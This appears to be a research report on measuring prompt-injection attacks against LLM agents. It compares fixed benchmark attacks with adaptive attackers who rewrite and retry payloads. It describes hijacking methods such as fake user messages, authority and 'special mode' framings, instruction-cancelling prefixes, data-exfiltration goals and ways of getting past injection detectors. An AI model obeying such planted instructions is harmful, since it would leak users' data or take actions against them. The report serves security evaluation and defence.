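# Why deterministic benchmark harnesses can understate attack success on modern instruction-tuned models

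## What a deterministic attack benchmark measures

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. An attacker plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of, or in addition to, the user's. To measure how vulnerable a system is, researchers run it on prepared tasks that contain planted text and count how often the attack succeeds. Most of these benchmarks are deterministic, or nearly so. They fix the attack texts, the system's setup, how the model picks its words and the scoring rule in advance, so repeated runs give almost the same success rate. On recent models that rate is often close to zero, but the same models fail far more often when an attacker can rewrite the text or try again.

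Instruction-tuned models are pre-trained on a large body of text, then trained further to follow instructions and usually to refuse some of them. An agent is such a model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to read an inbox, fetch a web page or move money. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop. The model receives a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user. It may look up documents and reason about a plan. It then produces a tool call (a tool's name and some parameters), the surrounding software executes the call, the result goes back into the model's context, and the loop repeats. This shared context makes the agent vulnerable because the model processes trusted text from the developer and user and untrusted text from web pages as one sequence, with little more than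 separators between them.

An injection is direct when the attacker types it to the model as a user, and indirect when it arrives through a document, a web page or a tool's output. Agent benchmarks mostly concern the indirect kind, in which the planted text need not look like a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines an indirect injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no right to determine. In one of the paper's cases, a buyer's dispute evidence claims a refund of $1,074.99 where the order record authorizes $899.99. This is an attack even if the buyer states the figure as plain fact.

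An episode is one run of the agent on one user task with one attack. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The harness, the software that runs the benchmark, sets up a simulated bank, writes the attack text (the payload) into something the agent is likely to read, and gives the agent the user's request. The agent opens the file, reads the bill and perhaps the payload, and makes one or two transfers. When the agent stops, a program checks the simulated accounts and records whether money went to the attacker.

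### Two constructions from 2024

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern that most later ones follow. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments that keep state, so an email sent in step three is still in the outbox at step ten. Each environment has user tasks and injection tasks (the attacker's goals), and the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment.

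| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases recombine 27 goals, so a model that reliably refuses one of the workspace goals gets credit for resisting 40 attacks. Every user task has a list of the tool calls that solve it. The harness uses this list to put the payload into the output of a tool the task needs, which favours the attacker. Each injection task has a function that scores the attack by checking whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred this to a language model judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

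AgentDojo has since grown, so a score on it is incomplete without the version. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 pairings, and the US government dataset *agentdojo inspect* lists new tasks on mass data theft that the maintainers have merged into the original.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is simpler and larger. It pairs each of 17 user cases, which each have one tool that returns outside content, with each of 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the attacker cases do direct harm, such as unlocking a door, and 32 steal data. Each test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool. The harness gives the agent a prepared response containing the attacker's instruction and checks what it does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. For data theft,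 the agent must fetch the private data and then send it off, with GPT-4 simulating the response of the tool that fetches it.

InjecAgent runs each case once with the bare instruction and once with a fixed prefix that tells the model to disregard everything earlier. The prefix about doubled the attack success rate on a GPT-4 agent, from 24% to 47%. Zhan and colleagues list the single fixed prefix among their limitations and call it a "point-in-time approach" that developers could easily filter out. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo is "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", but many of its users have treated it as one. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) observe in *AUTOPI* that most reported success rates still come from a small fixed set of hand-written strings.

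### Four things a harness can hold fixed

"Deterministic" covers four separate choices, and a benchmark can make any one of them without the others.

The payload list is the set of attack texts. If every model is tested on the same texts, a difference between two models cannot come from the skill of the attack writer. A fixed list is also cheap to use because nobody has to search for attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 cases on GPT-4o would cost about US$35. However, the list becomes less effective as newer models become resistant to its texts.

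The agent profile is everything about the attacked agent except the model's weights: the system prompt, tools, permissions, memory, surrounding code and how open-ended the user's task is. AgentDojo gives all models the same default system prompt, with additions for a few that need them. Keeping the profile fixed lets researchers attribute differences in scores to the model, but each score is then specific to that profile.

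Decoding is the rule for turning the model's probabilities into words. The usual choice is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of one). Evaluators commonly request it by setting the temperature to 0. With decoding fixed, one run per case seems enough. Fixed decoding also makes regression testing possible, in which a developer changes a defence, reruns the suite and attributes any difference in the results to that change.

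The scoring rule determines what counts as a successful attack. AgentDojo counts an attack only if it achieves the attacker's goal. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any attack that diverts the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker's goal isn't met. The two rules can give very different success rates on the same transcripts, and both are defensible. Fixing one in advance at least stops the evaluator from choosing between them after seeing the results.

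Current benchmarks still combine the four in much this way. Zhang and colleagues run their 90 cases in deterministic environments at temperature 0, check amounts and recipients with code, and use a language-model judge only to interpret free-form text. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scores in 97.2% of sampled judgments.

Decoding is the only one of the four that evaluators cannot hold completely constant. Computers round when they add, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. A server that handles many requests at once may change that order when the batch size changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites an argument by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that this dependence on the batch often explains why users see different answers at temperature 0, even where each calculation is repeatable for a given batch. If two candidate tokens are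 nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then diverges. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found such divergences when only the type of GPU, the number of GPUs or the batch size changed.

The effect on security scores can be larger than rounding error. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey in which changing only the engine, the software that executes the model, moved the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) by 8.9 percentage points on identical weights. Reruns on one unchanged server should vary less, and for most purposes a harness at temperature 0 can fairly be called "nearly deterministic". But when two laboratories run the same list and their results differ by a few points, the difference may have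 nothing to do with the models.

### The attack success rate as a product

The headline number is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of episodes that the harness scores as successful attacks. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, write it as an average of ones and zeros, where y is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal in episode j and 0 if it did not:

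ASR = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

A single average hides the fact that several things must happen in turn before an episode scores 1. The agent has to read the payload (exposure). Having read it, the agent has to take up the instruction (adoption). It has to carry the action through (completion), and the scorer has to recognize the result. The ASR is the product of the four chances, each conditional on the step before:

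ASR = P(exposed) × P(adopted, given exposed) × P(completed, given adopted) × P(counted, given completed)

The formula assumes that the scorer never counts an attack that did not happen. Any false positives must be added to the result. An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader can miss by looking only at the product.

| Step (invented numbers) | Episodes | Share of the step before |
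|---|---|---|
| Episodes run | 100 | |
| Agent read the payload | 70 | 70% |
| Agent adopted the instruction | 14 | 20% |
| Agent completed the action | 10 | 71% |
| Scorer counted a success | 8 | 80% |

The ASR is 8%, yet one in five of the agents that saw the payload tried to obey it. Evaluators can remove the effect of payloads the agent never saw by reporting the conditional ASR, which counts only exposed episodes and here is 8 out of 70, or 11.4%. That still leaves out six agents that tried to follow the attacker's instruction but either failed or succeeded in a way the scorer did not detect. Suppose a second hypothetical model reads the payload in all 100 episodes, adopts the instruction in 8, and completes all 8, each of which the scorer counts. Its ASR is also 8%, though it adopts the instruction in only 8% of the episodes where it reads the payload, compared with 20% for the first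 model. Giving both models a better tool for making transfers would raise the first model's ASR but leave the second's unchanged.

Real agents show the same gaps. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), with each extra turn before the payload appears, the agent fails to reach it in another three or four of the 20 scenarios. The gap between adoption and completion can be much wider. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports results from WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, in which simple hand-written injections hijacked agents in up to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The WASP paper calls this "security by incompetence". Both figures are maxima, so their ratio is not the completion rate of any one agent, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

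An agent's inability to carry out an injected task is not a reliable defense, because the next model may be more capable. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) notes that an agent may also appear to resist an injection only because following it takes too many steps. Its experiments therefore vary whether the attacker's goal is on the current page, one link away or several links away. AgentDojo can test whether an agent is able to do an injection task at all by running the task as if the user had asked for it.

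Researchers can also measure the factors one at a time. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the agent OpenClaw, first tests whether the agent accepts the planted content, for instance by writing it into a file it keeps between sessions. The study then tests whether the agent executes the harmful action once the content is there. Where acceptance was uncertain, the experimenters put the poisoned text in the file themselves, which set the chance of acceptance to 100% and let them measure the chance of execution directly.

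### Understated relative to what

A harness that reports a 2% attack success rate (ASR) on its own list may be entirely right about that list. It can understate attack success only relative to some other quantity. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of the probability of success under a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, resources and information, and what counts as success. The system prompt, temperature and decoding scheme are part of the configuration under test, and the judge is part of the measuring instrument. Changing any of these may change what the ASR estimates.

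The rest of this report compares the harness's fixed list of attacks with an attacker who can choose the text and retry. Such an attacker does at least as well as the fixed list. Let y(c, a) = 1 if text a succeeds on case c, and 0 if it fails. A harness with one fixed text a₀ reports the average of y(c, a₀) over all cases. An attacker who can try every text in a set succeeds on a case if any of them works, so the attacker's success rate is the average over all cases of the largest y(c, a) in the set. If the set includes a₀, this rate cannot be lower than the harness's.

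*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task, revising them in response to what the agent did, success rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The gain was smaller and uneven when Sakib and colleagues let the attacker choose only whether to put an unchanged payload in a tool's output or its description. Using the more successful location for each of 13 models added 9.1 points to the average attack success rate, but the median gain was only 1.4 points, and a couple of models accounted for much of the average gain.

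A typical attacker does not get 64 attempts without risk. Damianakis and Psounis, who test with repeated attempts and full knowledge of the user's task, say that their numbers favour the attacker and do not estimate risk in the wild, where attackers rarely know the target's set-up and risk getting caught each time they fail. Fixed harnesses also make assumptions that favour the attacker. AgentDojo puts the payload where the agent will encounter it, and InjecAgent assumes the agent is exposed to it. A fixed list could well overstate the success of a stranger who sends one generic message to thousands of inboxes.

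A low ASR, which people often call "conservative", is cautious only as a lower bound on a model's vulnerability. Each success demonstrates a weakness, and apart from scoring errors and chance variation, a better attacker working on the same set-up could only add to the successes. The same figure is not a cautious upper bound, because it treats attacks nobody tried as if they had failed. A lower bound is enough to show that a weakness exists, but someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a bank account needs an upper bound, which a fixed list of attacks does not supply. In the *BrowseSafe++* results, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks, and after the adaptive search the success rate was more than 130 times higher.

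## Why fixed attack texts lose their effect on newer models

AgentDojo includes a hand-written attack text that claims to be a message from the user and tells the assistant to do something else first. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) ran this text unchanged on five models with no added defence, using 389 of AgentDojo's cases. The attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and in 6.9% on its GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026. Both models faced the same text, user tasks and attacker's goals, so a harness that relied on this text would have recorded a large fall in attack success when only the model had changed.

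A model's release date explains only part of the difference, and who trained it seems to matter at least as much. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, carried out the attacker's goal in one of 389 cases. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which came out later, did so in 22.6% of cases.

### How a published text loses its force

Once an attack text is public, people who build defences can train a detector on it and similar texts. PIGuard, a small classifier for spotting injections, is one such detector. In Ma and colleagues' set-up, PIGuard scores each sentence that a tool returns, and the harness deletes flagged sentences before the agent reads them. With PIGuard in place, AgentDojo's standard attack text had a 0.0% success rate on all five models.

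A detector that blocks known attack texts may be much less effective against new ones. *BrowseSafe++*, a paper from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, trained a detector on 29,500 pairs of web pages that were identical except that one page in each pair contained an injection. In a later test, the detector blocked 94.53% of the pages that carried an original injection. But when an attacker could revise the injection and make up to 64 attempts per task, attacks on the protected agent still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks. The detector had passed the pages used in 848 of these 862 successful attacks.

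This is one reason some benchmark developers keep their attacks secret. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, withhold their prompts from the public, partly because developers could tune a model to known attacks without making it more robust in general. They add that the more of a benchmark is public, the harder it is to show that the tested models were not trained on it.

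Developers also train the agent's own model to resist injections. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's instructions first, the user's second, and text returned by tools last. They trained the model to respond as if any instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranked one were absent. *SecAlign* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs each injected input with two responses, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the first.

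Training against prompt injection should work best on attacks that resemble the training examples, most obviously commands placed where only data belongs, often with a phrase that cancels earlier instructions. InjecAgent's fixed prefix and AgentDojo's standard text both fit this pattern. The training probably helps less when the attacker's request looks like ordinary data, such as a changed account number on a bill. How much of the fall from 58.6% to 6.9% came from this training is unknown, since the two OpenAI models differ in many other ways.

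A fixed list of attack texts becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. *BrowseSafe++* records when a deployed browser agent came across each injection, from September 2025 to September 2026. Attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers had also seen 481 distinct combinations of attack type, position on the page and attacker's goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026, which they take as evidence that attacks keep diversifying. That count is weaker evidence than the changing mix, because a running total can only go up as more pages come in.

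### Seven browser agents under adaptive attack

The adaptive attack in *BrowseSafe++* works on one task at a time. The harness places a web page with its original injection in a sandbox, along with the tools, files and invented private data needed for the user's task, and runs the agent. A verifier then checks the agent's answer, the state of the sandbox, or both, against a goal the researchers set beforehand. If the attack fails, one language model reads the record of the run and suggests why, another writes a new version of the injection, and the harness resets the sandbox and tries again. The new version can differ in wording, formatting and position, but the attacker's goal, the user's task and the rest of the page stay the same. The search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

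The table gives the results for each agent, and its last two columns split the adaptive result by the attacker's goal. An answer goal concerns only what the agent tells the user, while a state goal requires a change in the sandbox, such as a sent message or an altered file.

| Agent | Original injection | Adaptive, all goals | Adaptive, state goals | Adaptive, answer goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
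| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% | 96.86% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% | 97.00% |

Attack success rates on the original injections poorly predict how the agents rank under adaptive attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 tie at 0.59% on the original injections, but their rates differ by almost 17 points under adaptive attack. Someone choosing an agent by its rate on the original injections would pick GPT-5.5, but adaptive attacks succeed far less often against Sonnet 5, whose rate on the original injections is about four times as high.

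The split by goal affects how to interpret the headline figure of 95%, because getting an agent to put a false or unwanted sentence in its answer is much easier than getting it to act, at least on the two most resistant agents. Attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded for 40.57% of the answer goals and 7.90% of the state goals. *BrowseSafe++* does not split the results for the original injections this way, so the size of the rise for actions alone is unknown.

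Some tasks also seem easy to attack whichever agent does them. All seven agents failed on the same 284 of the 1,024 tasks, although the attacker searched separately against each agent. Sonnet 5 failed on about 314 tasks, so roughly nine in ten of its failures were on tasks where every other agent failed too.

Of the benchmark's 38,675 injected pages, 32,187 carry injections that the browser agent encountered during the preceding year, and the rest come from the earlier BrowseSafe benchmark. Years of public exposure therefore cannot explain most of the low success rate in the first column. A more likely reason is that the injections were not written for these particular agents and tasks.

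The way the researchers collected the injections may have lowered the rate further. A page became a candidate only if a classifier flagged it or its text matched one of 25 patterns. Three language models then cast six votes on whether the page contained an injection, and it stayed in the set only if at least four were yes. Subtle injections that these checks missed would not have entered the benchmark. The researchers label 37,095 of the 38,675 injections as explicit in style, which is consistent with subtle ones having been missed.

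### How much comes from rewriting and how much from retrying

Unlike a fixed list, an attacker with 64 attempts can improve the text, and the agent has more chances to make a mistake. *BrowseSafe++* did not run the original injection 64 times unchanged, so it offers no direct comparison of these two effects. Assuming that every retry of the original text has the same independent chance of success as the first attempt gives a rough upper limit on what retrying could do. The true effect is probably smaller, because in practice a text that fails once on a given task is likely to fail on it again.

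Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a first-attempt rate of 4.00%. If each retry of the same attack text had an independent 4% chance of success, eight retries would succeed on about 28% of tasks. The adaptive search had reached 78.91% by its eighth attempt, so rewriting accounts for at least 50 points of the rise up to then. At 64 attempts, the comparison is no longer useful for this model, because retrying alone could in theory reach 93%, about what the search achieved. GPT-5.5 had a far lower first-attempt rate, and 64 retries would reach about 27%, compared with 65.23% for the search. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, more than twice the actual result, so the assumption of independent retries is very generous.

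*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found a smaller rise. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another over as many as 15 rounds. The attacker sees the earlier responses and changes its approach, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeed 0 to 1% of the time on the first turn. Over 15 rounds, the rate is 8.3% to 19.0%, depending on the defender. If each try had a 1% chance of success, 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 14% of the time, so much of this rise could come from retrying.

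The attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* wrote their attack texts during the test, and these texts had little similarity to attacks in existing benchmarks. They still almost never worked on the first turn. A success rate near zero on a single attempt is therefore not a sign that the attack text is out of date.

Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone, so even an adaptive test can miss many attacks that other attackers would find. The averages also hid large differences between defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time on Opus and 7% on GPT-5.4. The 60% is imprecise because there were few runs per scenario (its 95% confidence interval is 36% to 80%), but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance alone.

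An older experiment more clearly separates the effect of rewriting attacks from the effect of retrying them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released three months earlier. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for it, using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace environment, and tested them on held-out tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

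The new attacks were also fixed texts by the time they were tested, and AgentDojo normally gives an attack one attempt per case, so most of that 70-point difference must come from writing the attacks for that specific model. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which suggests that the red teamers found weaknesses in the model and not just quirks of the Workspace tasks. Retrying helped too, but less. In a separate test on five injection tasks, making 25 attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is now two years old, so these numbers are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can resist known attacks and still be very vulnerable to new ones.

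Tests against filters also help separate the effect of rewriting an attack from the effect of making more attempts. A classifier such as PIGuard should give the same text the same score each time, so resending a blocked text should not help. On GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, AgentDojo's standard text had a 0.0% success rate, while Ma and colleagues reached 26.0% after two rounds of rewriting, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds, before the number of attempts could have made much difference.

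### Where rewriting recovered little

The same method often raised attack success very little on newer models. The table gives attack success rates for the standard AgentDojo text and for the best rewritten text, with and without the PIGuard filter.

| Model | Standard text, no defence | Rewritten, no defence | Standard text, PIGuard | Rewritten, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
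| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Without a filter, rewriting raised success on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 by about seven cases out of 389 each. Ma and colleagues report single estimates without confidence intervals and say they do not treat small differences as findings. Results were also modest for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a larger model they tested separately. The standard text succeeded in under 10% of cases with no defence and in none behind the PIGuard filter. Rewriting raised success behind the filter to 8.2% overall, slightly more than the standard text achieved without a filter, and to 13.2% in the banking environment.

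Without a filter, the rewritten text did worse than the standard one on three of the five models. Subtler texts tend to be worse than blunt commands at getting a poorly defended model to obey. Ma and colleagues' search also could not fall back on the standard text. It started from existing attacks but had to return a newly written one, so that the result would measure what rewriting adds. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better for each target.

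Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 59.45% of state goals in *BrowseSafe++* but in only 1.8% of cases in *AutoDojo*. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacker gets up to 64 attempts at a single task and learns from what the agent did in each failed run. In *AutoDojo*, the attacker gets six rounds to write one text that has to work across all the user requests that lead an agent to read it, and learns only how many times each version succeeded. The tasks and agent set-ups also differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the attacker's budget alone.

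It isn't obvious which attacker to plan for. Someone who posts a fake hotel review for any agent to read is closer to the attacker in *AutoDojo*, while someone who knows what a particular company's agent does each day and can test attacks on a copy of it is closer to the one in *BrowseSafe++*. For DeepSeek-v4-Pro, GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5, the *AutoDojo* results suggest that the standard list understates the *AutoDojo* kind of attacker's chances by a few points.

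### A success rate of 1.39% over 45 models

A low rate of unsafe behaviour can look more conclusive than it is when it comes from a large number of models and runs. In the self-published project *AgentKillChain*, O'Connor (2026) ran 40 attack scenarios once on each of 45 models. Of the 1,800 runs, 25 (1.39%) showed any sign of unsafe behaviour, and 35 of the models showed none.

The 40 scenarios come from eight families of attack, each placed in five kinds of workflow, and the attack text hardly changes within a family. Most of the 1,800 runs therefore repeat a small number of short, public texts. One family, which uses an instruction to run a file-reading tool under the pretext of a routine check, produced 16 of the 25 unsafe results. Two others, which hide a blunt command in web-page code or formatted text, produced none in a combined 450 runs. This is reasonable evidence that the crudest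 published injections rarely work on current models in a simple agent.

A score of zero on this list is weak evidence that a model is secure. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored zero alongside Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-v4-Flash also scored zero, though AgentDojo's standard text, which is also fixed and public, succeeded against it in 22.6% of cases. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored zero here, but the adaptive attacker in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against them on about 95% of tasks. These tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but a model that scores zero on one test can clearly still be vulnerable in another.

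A model could also get a perfect score of zero without resisting any attack, by refusing every request, because *AgentKillChain* did not measure whether the agents completed the user's task. It recorded refusals in 59.78% of runs. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". O'Connor acknowledges most of the project's limits, including the single pass, the simulated tools and scoring rules that can miss subtle unsafe behaviour. He calls the result an initial baseline for one controlled agent design, not a definitive ranking of model security.

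### Attacks and models that do not fit the pattern

Outside agent benchmarks, the best-known attacks are jailbreaks, and many are several years old. Maple and colleagues adapted a selection of published jailbreaks and could not reproduce some of the reported success rates. One reason they suggest is that the models in the original papers "may have been more susceptible" than newer ones. They also point out that papers define success differently. Some count any response that isn't an outright refusal, while others require the model to provide what the attacker asked for. Attacks tuned to one model also often transfer badly to others. These results are consistent with attacks losing their effect on newer models, but they don't show how much of the shortfall this explains.

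Across eight open-weight models, the published jailbreaks still raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. The rise averaged about 21 percentage points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger models. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including real robustness, scoring errors and models failing to understand the altered prompts. The comparison by size is tentative because the sample is small and the researchers chose the settings for each attack partly by how well it worked on two small models.

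Newer models sometimes follow old-style injections even when they can recognise them. In another part of *BrowseSafe++*, fifteen models worked on pages with unrevised injections and were told to complete everything without pausing for confirmation. A judge model counted an injection as followed if the agent took any step towards carrying it out, even without completing the attacker's goal. In a separate test, the same models had to say whether each page contained an injection.

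On 19.74% of pages, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged the injection in one test but followed it in the other. The figure was 15.83% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, 1.97% for GPT-5.5 and 1.59% for GPT-6 Astra. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, missed the injection and followed it on 18.95% of pages. On this looser measure, some of the newest models are about as easy to influence with a fixed text as a small model two years older. In the adaptive experiment, an attack counted as a success only if it achieved the attacker's whole goal, and first attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded on only 2.05% of tasks. The two experiments also used different instructions, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the gap.

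Tool poisoning is a clearer exception. In these attacks, the attacker plants text in a tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark of these attacks, found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's. Training a model to distrust what tools return may not help much, because a tool's description usually reaches the model together with the developer's setup, even if a stranger wrote it.

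The claim that fixed attack texts lose their effect is strongest for blunt, published commands in the data an agent reads, when the harness counts only completed attacks and the target is a recent model whose developer trained it to resist injections. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are good examples of such models. The claim is much weaker for small open-weight models, for text in tool descriptions and for harnesses that count partial compliance. It also does not hold for every new model, since AgentDojo's standard text still succeeds against DeepSeek-v4-Flash more than one time in five.

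## How the form of the payload changes the result

An attacker who rewrites a failed payload can change its wording, layout and position at once, and also learns from each failure. To isolate the effect of form, researchers keep the attacker's goal fixed and prepare several versions of the payload in advance. The versions differ in five main ways.

| What varies | Ways to put the same goal |
|---|---|
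| Framing | A plain request, an official order, a favour to the user, or a new role for the agent |
| Imitation of trusted formatting | Ordinary text, or text laid out like a message from the developer or user |
| Fit with the user's task | A separate task, or a false fact that changes the outcome of the user's own task |
| Splitting | One instruction, a made-up conversation that leads up to it, or parts spread over several sources |
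| Channel | The output of a tool, or the description that tells the model what the tool does |

### One request in four wordings

The framing experiment in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* changed only the wording of the payload. GPT-4o-mini worked through 20 scenarios, such as listing the week's meetings or summarising a financial report, and the harness put the payload in the output of the first tool in each task. Each scenario had four versions of the payload, all asking for the same action on the same target, such as sending data to a particular address. The neutral version simply added the request. The helpful version said the action would make the answer more complete, the authority version presented it as an urgent official order, and the persona version told the agent that it was in a special mode that required the action.

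| Wording | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 25% | 11% to 47% |
| Helpful | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Authority | 12 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| Persona | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |

The paper reports that no pairwise comparison was statistically significant, but it compared the other wordings only with the authority version. The comparison closest to significance, authority against neutral, gave p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper did not test the widest gap, between persona and neutral. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p of about 0.004 for that pair, which stays below 0.05 after correcting for all six possible pairs. Wording therefore very likely mattered, although 20 scenarios are too few to say by how much. The order of the helpful, authority and persona versions could easily be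 due to chance.

The study did not compare the different wordings on any model newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. On Claude Haiku 4.5 it tested only the authority wording, which never succeeded, so the result doesn't show whether the other three would have done better, or by how much.

### Why attack strength is not a single scale

If payloads ran from weak to strong on one scale, a harness could test the strongest and skip the rest. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, built such a scale into a simulated agent. Their harness runs real code for the tools and the defences, but in most of their experiments a formula takes the place of the language model and decides whether the agent obeys an injected instruction:

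P(obey) = σ(a₀ + u + b·s − δ)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. a₀ is the model's baseline susceptibility, u adjusts for the task, s is the strength of the attack, b is the weight given to strength, and δ is the protection from defensive instructions in the prompt. Aljumaily and colleagues set a₀ to −1.1 and b to 1. With no task adjustment and no defence, the model's chance of obeying is then 25% at strength 0, 48% at strength 1 and 71% at strength 2. Because b is positive, this chance always rises with attack strength.

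They then checked the formula against a real model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small one with open weights. The model had to summarise a document containing a request for a harmless tool call. The request came in six versions, numbered 0 to 5 in order of supposed strength. Each percentage in the table comes from 24 samples.

| Supposed strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed, no defensive prompt | 4.2% | 20.8% | 50.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
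| Obeyed, defensive prompt | 0.0% | 16.7% | 45.8% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The level 2 version claimed that the document's owner required the action. The level 3 version posed as an urgent system notice and told the model to keep quiet about it. Level 3 sounds more forceful, but without a defensive prompt the model obeyed it once in 24 samples, compared with 12 times for level 2. The formula cannot produce that drop with any a₀ and positive b, and Aljumaily and colleagues reject the formula (p of about 10⁻⁹). They conclude that the levels are different kinds of attack, not points on one scale.

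The formula also overestimated the effect of the defensive prompt. In the formula, such a prompt cuts the odds of obedience by more than three quarters, but the model obeyed in 20 of 144 samples without the prompt and 18 of 144 with it.

The measurements have some weaknesses. Aljumaily and colleagues did not keep the raw outputs, so they reconstructed the counts from printed percentages. At levels 4 and 5, only 58% and 50% of the outputs were readable tool calls, so the low rates there may reflect a small model's trouble with the format more than resistance. They report no such problem at levels 2 and 3. A model this small is also a poor guide to which wording would work best on a large one.

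A second experiment suggests that renumbering the texts by how well they worked would not fix the scale, because the new order would not hold for other models and defences. Aljumaily and colleagues ran 13 agent tasks on Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B. On both models, the type of attack that worked best against the undefended agent was no longer the best once the harness marked outside text as data. On the smaller model, a third type did best after they added a detector. The 156 attack episodes for each defence cover several types, so some types may have come first by only a narrow margin.

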